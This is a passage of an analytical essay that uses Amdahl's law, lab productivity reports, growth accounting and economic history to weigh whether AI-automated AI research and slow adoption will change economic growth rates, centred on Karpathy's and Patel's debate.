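The work that humans still have to do limits how much AI can speed up research. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI makes 90 percent of a 100-hour project instant, the project takes 10 hours, so research goes ten times as fast. At 99 percent, it takes one hour, a hundredfold speedup. The limit disappears only when AI does all of the work.

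Suppose writing assembly code once took 60 percent of a programmer's time. A perfect compiler would make the programmer 2.5 times as fast, and any further speedup would have to come from automating a different part of the job. Every tool on Karpathy's list has this kind of ceiling, which is Chollet's point about bottlenecks. A system that could do everything a researcher does would have no such ceiling, and in this respect it would differ in kind from a compiler.

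The slider can move smoothly all the way, without the sudden jump that Karpathy accuses his opponents of assuming. Going from nothing to 50 percent automation doubles the speed of research, and so does going from 98 to 99 percent. Most of the acceleration therefore comes at the end, and someone who extrapolates from the early part will miss it.

In Karpathy's march of nines, each nine takes the same amount of work, but that means the same amount of time only if the speed of the work doesn't change. Applied to the automation of research, the rule can produce a runaway. Suppose the first nine, when AI can do 90% of research, takes ten years at today's speed. Research would then be ten times as fast, so the second nine would take one year and the third about five weeks. Karpathy's rule is about the reliability of products, though, and nobody knows whether it holds for the share of research that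 AI can do.

The calculation assumes that automated work takes no time, but much of AI research consists of running experiments, which do take time. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and the rest on the final training runs of its products. If experiments take up half the time of a project and AI can't shorten them, research can at most double in speed, even if AI does everything else. Better researchers might need fewer experiments, or learn more from small ones. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how far research labour can substitute for computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

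### Autoresearch

Karpathy's autoresearch, which improved nanochat's training in March 2026, automated some of this work. According to Garry's List, an agent may edit the file that contains the model and its training procedure, but not the one that prepares the data. The agent makes a change, trains the model and keeps the change if the result is better.

In a post quoted in *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic* (Alberto, 2026), Karpathy says that about 20 of the roughly 700 changes the agent tried in two days lowered the validation loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't trained on. He then applied all 20 to a larger model, which Fortune (2026) describes as "still fairly small", and its training time fell by 11 percent. *Auto-research* (adlrocha) reports that the time needed to reach the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

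Karpathy had done this work every day for two decades, and he called it "wild" to see an agent do all of it alone. He predicted that every leading laboratory would do the same with swarms of agents, which he called "the final boss battle". The agents would try ideas on small models and move the promising ones to larger models.

The experiments averaged about four minutes each, which is possible only with a tiny model. If each had taken a day, running all 700 one after another would have taken almost two years. Laboratories can run experiments side by side, but that requires more chips. A change that helps a small model may not help a large one, so Karpathy's check on the larger model matters.

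Autoresearch is weak evidence against Karpathy's October claim that models are bad at code nobody has written before. A chart from a shorter run of 83 experiments, reproduced by Garry's List, shows that the agent mostly adjusted settings. It halved the batch size (the amount of data the model processes between updates), changed learning rates and reduced how much earlier text some layers could use. In the nanochat run, the agent also noticed that one component of the network, the value embeddings, had no regularisation. Karpathy had missed this, but regularisation is a standard technique for keeping weights from growing too large.

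His further claim that AI research needs such code looks weaker. Changes that required little new code produced an 11 percent saving in a program that an expert had already tuned by hand. Some progress in AI evidently comes from trying many ordinary changes, which an agent can do without being original.

In autoresearch, though, a commercial coding agent improved the training of nanochat, which is far too weak to do research. Training nanochat faster did nothing to improve the agent, so this wasn't yet a case of AI improving itself. For that, an agent has to improve the training of its own successor.

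### Karpathy's job at Anthropic

That nearly describes the job Karpathy took two months later. According to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic*, he joined Anthropic's pretraining team to help launch a group that uses Claude to speed up research on pretraining, the huge training runs that give Claude its basic knowledge. Roytburg (2026), in *Andrej Karpathy, OpenAI founding member and inventor of 'vibe coding,' defects to Anthropic*, describes the work as more or less teaching the autoresearch method.

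Taking the job doesn't contradict what he told Patel, which was that the laboratories would of course improve their models recursively. He could see his new group as another small movement of the slider, but he evidently thinks the feedback is strong enough to be worth working on.

Alberto suggests that if each Claude makes the next training run even 5 to 10 percent more efficient, the returns will compound. They would, but they would lead to an explosion only if the percentage gains grew or the time between generations shrank.

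The gains also have to be large compared with what laboratories achieve anyway. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. A laboratory would need nine or ten separate 11 percent savings a year to match that rate. One such saving would equal about six weeks of normal progress.

### What the laboratories report

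Most of the evidence on AI doing AI research comes from companies that sell AI. All the figures in this table are self-reported, either by a company or by people estimating their own productivity. The first comes from Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, and Cunningham and colleagues collect the others.

| Measure | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic, with its own models as raters |
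| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | About 8 times as many in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic |
| Gain in productivity from using Claude | About fourfold | Anthropic staff, in a survey for the Claude Mythos Preview system card |
| Research decisions in which the model did better than a human researcher | 50% for Claude models of 2025, 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026 | Anthropic |
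| Share of research computing used to run coding agents internally | Grew 100-fold in six months | OpenAI, July 2026 |
| Gain in productivity from using AI | 1.4- to twofold | Technical workers, in a METR survey |

The figures all show increases, but they measure different things. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, and a laboratory may use more computing power for agents because they are useful or because it has decided to try them everywhere. METR's 2025 trial also showed that developers can badly misjudge their own speed. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

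Claude "leads" 26 percent of this work under human supervision. Even if that share took no time, research would go only 1.35 times as fast as it would if people still did it at their old speed. To double the pace, AI would have to make half the work instant. Unsurprisingly, Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration. Still, the share rose from under 1 percent in six months, which is remarkable if the models rated the work fairly.

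On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the priorities. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful agent tasks that ran for four to eight hours needed human intervention. This intern is much more limited than the one Karpathy had in mind. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

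Independent tests are rarer, and their results are less favorable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers that had not yet been published. The agents did all the engineering by themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended in much the same way. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but they agree with METR's November update, in which the staff found none of the models' designs for new tests useful.

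System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, show a similar division. According to a summary by Cunningham and colleagues, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but solve few complex debugging problems. In the terms of Amdahl's law, much of the remaining work is choosing a good question, finding out why something failed and judging whether a result is sound. Nobody has measured what share of research these tasks make up.

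### Is the loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate in September 2026 of whether AI research could sustain its own acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In their model the loop sustains itself if

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\times\varepsilon_{R,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

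g_A and g_R are the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and of research effort. Both have been about threefold a year, so their ratio is 1. ε_C,A is the gain in capability from better algorithms, which past data put at about 6.5. On this estimate, tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the ECI. ε_R,C is the increase in research effort from each extra point, and it is almost unknown.

Progress has required research effort to triple every year, so AI could take over supplying that growth only if those 7 points were enough to triple research effort. Each point would have to raise it by roughly 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research as a whole about 15 percent more productive.

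The actual gain per point seems to be lower. The ECI rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. If AI gave researchers no advantage at the start of that period and a fourfold one at the end, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point increased the advantage by about 9 percent. The staff would have had to report a gain of around tenfold to reach the threshold. The gains in METR's survey would give only 2 to 4 percent per point, though few of the workers surveyed build frontier models.

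At 9 percent, the left side of the inequality is about 0.56, so each improvement provides a little over half of the push needed for another of the same size. The loop then fades unless laboratories keep adding researchers and chips. In this model, the feedback still makes growth about 2.3 times as fast as the outside inputs alone would. Karpathy's "business as usual" is a fair description of such a loop.

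But 9 percent is an average over 16 points, and the recent figure may be higher. Suppose, for illustration, that the first 11 points doubled productivity and the last 5 doubled it again. Each of the last 5 then raised it by about 15 percent, which is right at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback has been getting stronger, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. There are also errors in the other direction. Workers' estimates of their own speed leave out the time they spend waiting for experiments. And if research effort has grown faster than threefold a year since laboratories began to use coding agents, the first ratio is below 1 and the threshold is higher.

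In August 2025, experts and forecasters thought a large acceleration unlikely. For a METR study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, they estimated the chance that growth in effective computing power (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. The median estimate was 20 percent among experts and 8 percent among forecasters with strong track records. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent or higher chance that an AI system could build its own successor without people by the end of 2028. These forecasts are compatible, since an AI that can build its successor won't necessarily do it faster and faster.

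An acceleration could also begin and then stall. AI helps most with the parts of research where a program can check the result, and some of those have limited room for improvement. For example, if the code that runs a chip already uses half of the chip's capacity, perfect code would run only twice as fast. Much of what autoresearch found was tuning of this kind, where each success leaves less to find. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", which lasts until the parts that AI can't improve limit overall progress.

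A spurt in AI progress might not reach the rest of the economy. The abilities that speed up AI research, such as optimising code against a clear score, are narrower than the ones most employers pay for. Cunningham and colleagues show that progress in algorithms could speed up without economic growth speeding up too, if these broader abilities depend on data that better algorithms can't supply.

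## How slow adoption hides a technology in the growth figures

Faster AI research raises output only once people outside the laboratories use the results. Karpathy thinks adoption takes so long that AI will not visibly change economic growth. He told Patel that computers and mobile phones had not visibly changed it either.

Karpathy explained this with the iPhone. The first model, though remembered as a turning point, had no App Store, which Apple opened a year later, and lacked many other features that phones have now. Customers bought better versions at different times over the following decade, so each year's GDP included only a small part of the iPhone's effect, mixed with the effects of thousands of other changes that raised or lowered output. He expects AI to arrive with faults too, and to spread just as gradually.

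### What slow spread does to a growth rate

Suppose a technology raises output by a fraction G once everyone uses it, and spreads steadily over T years. The amount it adds to growth each year is

$$g = (1+G)^{1/T} - 1.$$

The table gives the result in percentage points a year for technologies of three sizes.

| Years to spread | Raises output by 10% | Raises output by 50% | Doubles output |
|---|---|---|---|
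| 5 | 1.9 | 8.4 | 14.9 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 4.1 | 7.2 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 30 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 2.3 |

Real technologies spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, but this changes little. If a technology that eventually raises output by 10 percent takes 30 years to go from a tenth of its eventual users to nine tenths, it adds about 0.35 percentage points to growth in its peak year.

A contribution of 0.3 points a year would go unnoticed, because US growth in a given year is typically about two points above or below its average. Averaging over ten years reduces this random variation to roughly 2/√10, or 0.6 points, which is still twice the contribution. A technology that added 1.9 points a year for five years would probably stand out, since random variation in a five-year average is about 0.9 points.

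Slow adoption easily hides a technology with the economic effect of the iPhone in the growth figures. A technology that doubled output would still be visible, because it would more than double the usual growth rate even if it took 30 years to spread. Karpathy's argument therefore holds only if AI has a fairly ordinary effect on output and also spreads slowly.

A technology may account for much of the growth even if nobody can see it in the figures. If all growth came from technologies that each raised output by 10 percent over 30 years, an economy growing at 2 percent a year would need about six of them spreading at any time, with a new one arriving roughly every five years. Without one of the six, growth would fall to about 1.7 percent, even though that technology's arrival never caused a visible jump. Patel suggested to Karpathy that the internet had helped keep growth at 2 percent in this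 way, and Karpathy agreed.

The same example also shows a gap in his argument. Average growth depends on how large the new technologies are and how often they arrive, not on how long they take to spread. If each took 5 years to spread instead of 30, growth would be bumpier but would still average 2 percent. If a new one arrived every two and a half years, growth would eventually rise to about 4 percent. With a 30-year spread, that rise would take 30 years, and growth would be only about 2.7 percent after ten. Slow adoption delays an acceleration but doesn't prevent it, so Karpathy also has to assume that AI won't make new technologies larger or more frequent.

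### Two percent a year since 1870

Karpathy and Patel talked about 2 percent growth over two or three centuries, but the steady record is shorter and is for output per person. *The Facts of Economic Growth*, by the economist Charles Jones (2016), puts US output per person at around $3,000 in 1870 and more than $50,000 in 2014, adjusted for inflation. That is nearly a 17-fold rise, or about 2 percent a year. Apart from the Great Depression, the path is close to a straight line on a logarithmic chart, where equal percentage gains take up equal space.

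Total GDP grew by more than 3 percent a year for much of the twentieth century, because the population was growing too. Its growth rate has been close to 2 percent only since about 2000. Any test of Karpathy's forecast against total GDP should allow for population growth. If the population grows by half a percent a year, 2 percent growth in GDP means only 1.5 percent per person.

The straight line is good evidence for Karpathy, because Americans adopted electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers along the way and none of them changed its slope for long. But growth was less steady than the line suggests. In Jones's figures, output per person grew by 2.5 percent a year from 1950 to 1973 and by 1.8 percent from 1973 to 1995. That difference of 0.7 points is larger than what the 10 percent technology adds to annual growth when it spreads over 20 or 30 years, so the effect of one invention is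 hard to see in a chart of the whole economy.

### Electric motors

Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David reported that in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. It took roughly two more decades for their share to reach half.

The delay was due in large part to the design of factory buildings. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long shafts under the ceilings, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. Early adopters often replaced the engine with a big electric motor and kept everything else, which saved little. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, build single-story factories with lighter roofs, and stop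 one machine without stopping the rest. Owners had little reason to tear down an old factory that still made money.

The gains from electric motors were large when they came. David found that efficiency growth in US manufacturing was about 5 percentage points a year higher in the 1920s than in the 1910s, and that the spread of electric motors could statistically explain about half of the increase. If manufacturing was a quarter of the economy, that half amounted to about 0.6 percentage points of overall annual growth. This supports Karpathy on the decades of waiting, but it also shows that a slowly adopted technology can raise growth quickly once people reorganise their work around it.

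### Computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Karpathy made a similar remark about computers 38 years later. But eight years after Solow wrote this, US productivity growth roughly doubled.

Economists study such changes with growth accounting, which splits the growth of output per hour into parts:

$$\Delta \ln\frac{Y}{H} = \sum_i s_i\,\Delta \ln\frac{K_i}{H} + s_L\,\Delta \ln q + \Delta \ln A.$$

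Y is output, H is hours worked and K_i is the amount of one kind of capital, such as computers or buildings, weighted by its share of all income, s_i. The middle term covers improvements in workers' skills, q, weighted by labour's share of income. A is what remains, which is how efficiently firms use everything they have. Economists calculate information technology's contribution by adding the gain from giving workers more computers and software to the efficiency gains of the firms that make those products.

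Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013) did this in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* Their results for US businesses outside farming are in percent or percentage points a year:

| Period | Growth in output per hour | Contribution of information technology |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–1995 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 1995–2004 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 2004–2012 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

Information technology accounts for about half of the acceleration after 1995 and more than half of the slowdown after 2004. Oliner and Sichel, in an earlier study of only the late 1990s, put its share of the acceleration at about two thirds. The method assumes that capital earns what it contributes, so it can't prove that computers caused these changes. Still, Karpathy is wrong that computers can't be found in the economic figures.

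Karpathy understandably missed the gains from computers. Jones's figures for output per person, which are much closer to the curve Karpathy was looking at, show growth of 2.1 percent a year from 1995 to 2007, only 0.3 points more than in the two decades before. In those earlier decades, women and baby boomers were joining the workforce, which raised output per person without making an hour of work more productive. As that effect faded, its loss hid much of what computers were adding.

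The first row of the table is also relevant to Solow's puzzle, because it shows that computers helped sustain productivity growth long before they sped it up. In the years when Solow couldn't see computers in the productivity statistics, information technology was already providing about half of all growth in output per hour. Without it, productivity would have grown by only about 0.8 percent a year, unless firms had found something else to invest in.

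The boost was modest by the standards of the AI debate. An extra 0.7 percentage points of growth a year for nine years left output per hour about 7 percent higher than it would have been. If AI does the same, an economy growing at 2 percent a year will grow at 2.7 percent for about a decade. This would refute Karpathy's forecast of an unchanged rate but be far below the 20 percent Patel had in mind.

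### What statisticians don't count

GDP values things at the prices people pay, so a free service adds little beyond the advertising that pays for it. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) asked Americans how much money they would accept to give up such services. The median answer for a year without search engines was about $17,500. In a similar exercise, Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated that generative AI was worth $97 billion to American users in 2024, beyond what they paid for it.

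These sums don't show that GDP figures greatly understate growth. People have always valued some things, such as clean water and antibiotics, at far more than their price, and GDP has never included the difference. And the $97 billion was only about a third of one percent of US output.

Some of AI's benefits could reduce measured output. If a chatbot translates a letter for free, the customer is better off, but the translator's fee disappears from GDP. And when a firm retrains its staff and rewrites its procedures around AI, the cost shows up immediately, but statisticians mostly don't count the new know-how as an investment. Measured productivity can then be too low for several years and too high later, when the firm uses that know-how. Factory owners went through something similar when they reorganised around electric motors.

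### How far AI has spread

People have taken up AI quickly by the usual standards. In the second quarter of 2026, 18.8 percent of people aged 15 to 64 worldwide used generative AI, according to Microsoft's September 2026 adoption report, as relayed by the Chinese site 凤凰网 in *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026). That is about a billion people, three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared. The share was 73.3 percent in the United Arab Emirates and 64.3 percent in Singapore, but 16.2 percent across the global South.

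The share of US firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to figures in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) and *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). At that pace, it would reach 50 percent in a little under five years. Electric motors took about 20 years to go from 5 to 50 percent of factory power.

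But a firm counts as a user long before AI changes what it produces. The consultancy McKinsey (2026) found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40 percent of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27 percent a year earlier. Only 37 percent of firms reported any effect on operating profit, the same as the year before. In the growth arithmetic, T is the time until the technology has had its full effect, which a count of users doesn't measure.

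Patel saw the same unevenness in October 2025. He said that, apart from chat subscriptions, AI companies earned most of their money from programmers, though a general technology should also have been helping consultants and accountants. He had tried to get models to rewrite transcripts and pick clips from his podcast, with little success. His friend Andy Matuschak, who designs tools for learning, had tried everything he could think of to make them write good flashcards. Karpathy didn't have a full explanation, but he pointed out that code is more structured than other text.

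A year later he returned to the subject in a post on X, by then as an employee of Anthropic. Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* sets out the four groups into which he divided the world:

- About 6 billion people have barely used a language model.
- Between 1 and 2 billion use free tools for things like searching and writing.
- About 20 million use the best public models professionally, mainly for programming and mathematics.
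- About 5,000 have access to the most advanced systems inside the laboratories, where thousands of agents can work together on one project.

ilsoftware.it's *Karpathy avverte* points out that these are rough guesses, not survey results, but Microsoft's figure supports the low end of his range for ordinary users. He wrote that "the majority of professionals still see only a modest uplift" while a small minority see extremely steep gains. Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026) reported that he had already complained in April that many people judge AI by one session with the free version of ChatGPT. The same article cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users attempt harder tasks and succeed more often.

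His numbers help explain why AI could be very powerful for some people and still hard to find in GDP. Suppose each of the 20 million professionals produces $100,000 a year. Together they produce $2 trillion, or about 1.7 percent of a world economy of roughly $120 trillion. If AI makes them 20 percent more productive, world output rises by a third of one percent, spread over the years they take to learn the tools. Economists would notice if AI doubled these professionals' output within a year, because that would add about 1.7 percent to world output.

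Karpathy also said that when thousands of agents work together, people can't keep up with what they produce. He mentioned the 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI published in October 2026, which he thought mathematicians might be reading for a while. A result that nobody has checked is of limited use to a firm, so the time people need to check results adds to the time a technology takes to spread.

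### Radiologists and call-centre workers

Karpathy and Patel discussed two jobs that people often expect AI to take. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five years AI would read scans better than they could. Karpathy told Patel that the prediction was "very wrong in a bunch of ways". Computers became very good at recognising things in images, but the profession kept growing, because the job is messy and includes much more than looking at scans.

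The figures for 2025 support him. Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) reports that American diagnostic radiology training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, 4 percent more than in 2024. It also cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images. If AI did all of that work instantly, a radiologist could handle at most 1/(1 − 0.36), or about 1.6, times as many cases. A hospital that ordered about 60 percent more scans would then need as many radiologists as before.

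Patel's idea is that if AI does 99 percent of a job, the rest of the work depends on the person who does the last 1 percent. That person can charge more until AI takes over that part too, and then the wage collapses. Patel wondered whether this was why radiologists' pay had risen, but Karpathy doubted that radiology was an example. Mousa puts radiologists' average income at $520,000 in 2025, 48 percent more than in 2015. US prices rose by about 36 percent over the same period, so the real increase was only about 9 percent, and a shortage of doctors could explain it just as well.

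Karpathy thought call centres were a much better test. A worker there has a series of short, similar conversations and changes a few entries in a database. The work is entirely digital and needs little knowledge of the rest of the company. He expected AI to take most of the calls but said he would wait a year or two before judging, because companies might cut staff and then rehire some of them.

The research firm Gartner found that half of the organisations that had expected to shrink their customer-service staff significantly by 2027 were abandoning the plan (Fortune, 2025). By contrast, the Indian company LimeChat said its agents would let clients cut the workers needed for 10,000 monthly queries by 80 percent. LimeChat's claim is a vendor's promise, and Gartner's finding predates the coding agents of December 2025, so neither is strong evidence of what current models can do on the telephone.

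Even if AI takes 80 percent of calls, the number of workers falls by less than 80 percent. Suppose 80 easy calls take 7.5 minutes each and 20 hard ones take 20 minutes each, for a total of 1,000 minutes. When AI takes the easy calls, 400 minutes of work remain, so the company still needs 40 percent of its staff, plus people to supervise the AI.

The best-known study of customer support, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), found a smaller change. It followed more than 5,000 workers as they got an assistant that suggested replies. On average, they resolved 15 percent more problems per hour, enough for a firm to handle the same number of calls with about 13 percent fewer staff. The assistant used a model from before ChatGPT, so the result is a better guide to early adoption than to what AI can do now. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted nearly 3 million customer-service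 representatives in the United States in 2023, many of them outside call centres, and projected 5 percent fewer by 2033. A fall that slow would fit Karpathy's account, but a steep drop in the next few years would be good evidence against it.

### Growth and productivity in 2026

The Bureau of Economic Analysis now estimates that US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second. Its first estimate for the third quarter was 3.4 percent, according to *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

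Growth in a single quarter is weak evidence of a trend. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) includes a chart showing growth of 0.1 percent in the first quarter of 2025, 4 percent in the second and 0.2 percent in the last. Growth for 2025 as a whole was 2.1 percent, and in September the Federal Reserve forecast 2.3 percent for 2026, according to the Russian financial site MFD.RU's *ВВП США в III квартале вырос на 4.3%* (2026). Those annual figures look like what Karpathy forecast.

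AI contributed to the summer's growth, but mostly because companies were spending money on it. Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026) reports that business spending on equipment rose at a 21.8 percent rate, the fastest since 2020, and links most of the upgrade in business investment to AI. Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) reports that data centre construction reached an annual pace of $105.2 billion in October, nearly double the figure a year earlier. The increase of about $50 billion is roughly 0.15 percent of US output.

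The chips inside those buildings cost far more, but many of them come from abroad. If a company imports $100 million of servers, investment rises by $100 million and BEA subtracts the same amount as imports, so the purchase adds nothing to GDP until somebody uses the servers to produce something. In the third quarter, spending by US consumers and businesses grew at a 5.8 percent rate, much faster than GDP, partly because some of it went to imports.

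Estimates that don't subtract imports give dramatic results. The economist Jason Furman left imports in when he calculated in September 2025 that investment in information-processing equipment and software had accounted for 92 percent of US growth in the first half of that year, and that everything else had grown at a rate of only 0.1 percent. He also warned that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower, so other parts of the economy would have grown more.

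AI can also affect GDP through share prices. According to Khaleej Times, richer households drove much of the growth in consumer spending after stock market gains made them wealthier, though an AI-led sell-off followed. Such spending depends on what investors expect from AI and can disappear if they change their minds.

BEA raised its investment figure mainly because BLS had revised software prices, according to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026). If statisticians lower their estimate of software prices while a firm's spending stays the same, they conclude that the firm bought more software, and real GDP rises. The whole revision to GDP growth was 0.9 points, three times what a technology that raises GDP by 10 percent adds in a year if it takes 30 years to spread. BEA will publish its next estimate on 23 December.

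Output per hour is a better place to look for AI's effect on how people work. It grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter, with output up 3.7 percent and hours up 0.1 percent, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). BLS published this figure before the revision to GDP, so it will probably go up. But output per hour was only 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, according to BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The second quarter's annual rate was also 2.1 percent, so the two quarters before it averaged about 1.4 percent.

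Productivity has grown 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2019. That 0.7-point increase is as large as the boost that Byrne, Oliner and Sichel attribute to information technology after 1995. But the recent period began three years before ChatGPT, and the pandemic changed which people worked and how. Growth in the latest year was also slightly below the average since 2019, when it should have been above average if AI had begun to raise it.

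More data centres can raise output per hour for a while on their own, because they produce a lot with few workers. To separate this effect from better ways of working, economists would look at A in the growth-accounting formula, but A depends on estimates of capital that arrive late and change often. Confirming an acceleration will take time in any case. The computer-age acceleration began around 1995, and economists were still arguing in 2000 about whether it was real.

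## Whether the growth rate itself could rise

A technology that barely shows in today's growth figures could still raise growth later. Patel spent about ten minutes of the interview arguing that AI would, and Karpathy's answers were less settled than the two percent forecast that people quote.

### What each of them said

Karpathy brought up GDP, but Patel supplied the 2 percent figure. Karpathy had just agreed that AI would continue a "hyper-exponential" trend, and Patel asked which of two trends he meant. In the first, growth rose from almost nothing to 2 percent a year over the last 10,000 years, so AI might raise it to 20 or even 200 percent. In the second, growth stayed at 2 percent over the last two or three centuries, even as steam engines, railways, electricity and computers followed one another. Karpathy answered that the rate had stayed roughly constant, and Patel replied that this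 was true only of the recent past. Patel then stated the 2 percent forecast, and Karpathy agreed to it.

Both trends can describe the past accurately, because a curve that steepens over millennia can look like a steady exponential for 150 years. But they can't both continue, since the growth rate would rise again under the long trend and stay the same under the recent one. Karpathy accepted the long trend but forecast that the rate would stay the same.

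Patel expected the growth rate to rise because the Industrial Revolution had already taken it from 0.2 to 2 percent, and because an AGI would be labour itself rather than another tool for workers. Karpathy said he was "a little bit suspicious" of records from before the Industrial Revolution, though he had no strong opinion about them. He also told Patel that he was open to persuasion. At the end he said that it was really hard to tell, and that he understood Patel's view but didn't "intuitively feel" it.

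### Growth before and after 1820

The usual source for growth over such long periods is the work of the economic historian Angus Maddison. His book *The World Economy* (2001) gives these average rates, in percent a year:

| Period | World output | World output per person |
|---|---|---|
| Year 0–1000 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 1000–1820 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 1820–1998 | 2.21 | 1.21 |

Patel's figures of 0.2 and 2 percent match the column for total output almost exactly. The steady 2 percent US growth since 1870 is per person, so he and Karpathy were mixing two measures. Growth sped up on both measures, and by a larger factor on the per-person one.

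Karpathy's suspicion of the old figures is fair, because nobody measured output in the year 1000. For the earliest dates, Maddison multiplied a rough estimate of the population by an income he assumed was close to the minimum people need to live, so the second decimal place in his early growth rates means very little.

But better records could change only the estimated date or size of the acceleration, not whether it happened. American output per person was around $3,000 in 1870, in recent prices. If incomes had already been growing at 2 percent a year for three centuries, they would have multiplied about 380-fold, and people in 1570 would have lived on about $8 a year. Nobody can survive on that, so growth must have been far slower before the nineteenth century.

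The change was also gradual. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated that British output grew by about 0.7 percent a year from 1760 to 1780, 1.3 percent from 1780 to 1801 and 2 percent from 1801 to 1831. The growth rate took about half a century to triple, during the decades of the steam engine and the cotton mill. Patel made this point when Karpathy accused him of waiting for a magical event. He said that someone who looked closely at 1770 or 1870 would find no single key invention, yet the economy had moved to a much faster rate of growth.

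### One accelerating curve or separate eras

People who expect AI to raise growth often want more from history than one precedent. They want a rule that predicts the next rise. The economist Michael Kremer proposed one in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Suppose each person has the same small chance of a useful idea, and everyone can copy it. Twice as many people then have twice as many ideas. Before modern times, better technology mostly meant more food, and more food meant more people. If P is the population and c is a constant, then

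$$\frac{dP}{dt} = cP^{2}.$$

This is the equation Ord uses for AI research, with r equal to 2. The percentage growth rate rises in proportion to the population, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Kremer found that population growth had risen with population for most of history. He also compared regions that rising seas cut off from each other at the end of the last ice age. By 1500, the largest region, Eurasia and Africa together, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania.

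A curve like this reaches infinity at a definite date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to world population and got a date of 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked in the late 1960s at about 2 percent a year and has since fallen below 1 percent, because people had fewer children as they became richer. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted a similar curve, with random shocks added, to world output. In his median projection, output becomes infinite in 2047. He took this as a sign that growth is unstable over long periods, not as a forecast.

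In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel doubted that the data can support such a curve. He argued that the early population figures are too uncertain to distinguish one smoothly accelerating process from a few separate eras, each with its own growth rate. The economist Robin Hanson had described such eras in 2000, estimating that the world economy doubled about every thousand years under farming and has doubled about every 15 years under industry.

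If growth came in separate eras, it wouldn't have to keep speeding up, and the strongest version of the "hyper-exponential" trend would be wrong. Growth could also change eras again, so the pattern doesn't support a permanent rate of 2 percent either. Hanson used it to speculate about a future economy that doubles in weeks. Karpathy told Patel that he could find no precedent in the statistics for a jump in growth. The Industrial Revolution is a precedent for a roughly tenfold rise in the growth rate, though that rise took generations.

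### Workers that can be built

Kremer's feedback worked through population growth, and it broke down when richer families had fewer children. Patel ended his case by saying that population growth had driven much of economic growth and has stalled in the most advanced countries, but that AI could restart it. He imagined billions of minds about as capable as people, each starting companies and finding its own place in the economy as a skilled immigrant does, rather than one superintelligence thinking up inventions on a server.

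Economists would begin with a production function, a formula for how output depends on what goes in:

$$Y = A\,K^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}.$$

Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour, and A is the stock of ideas about how to use them. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, which first appeared as a working paper in 2017, take up an interpretation by the economist Joseph Zeira, in which α is the share of tasks that machines do. In the long run, output per worker grows at

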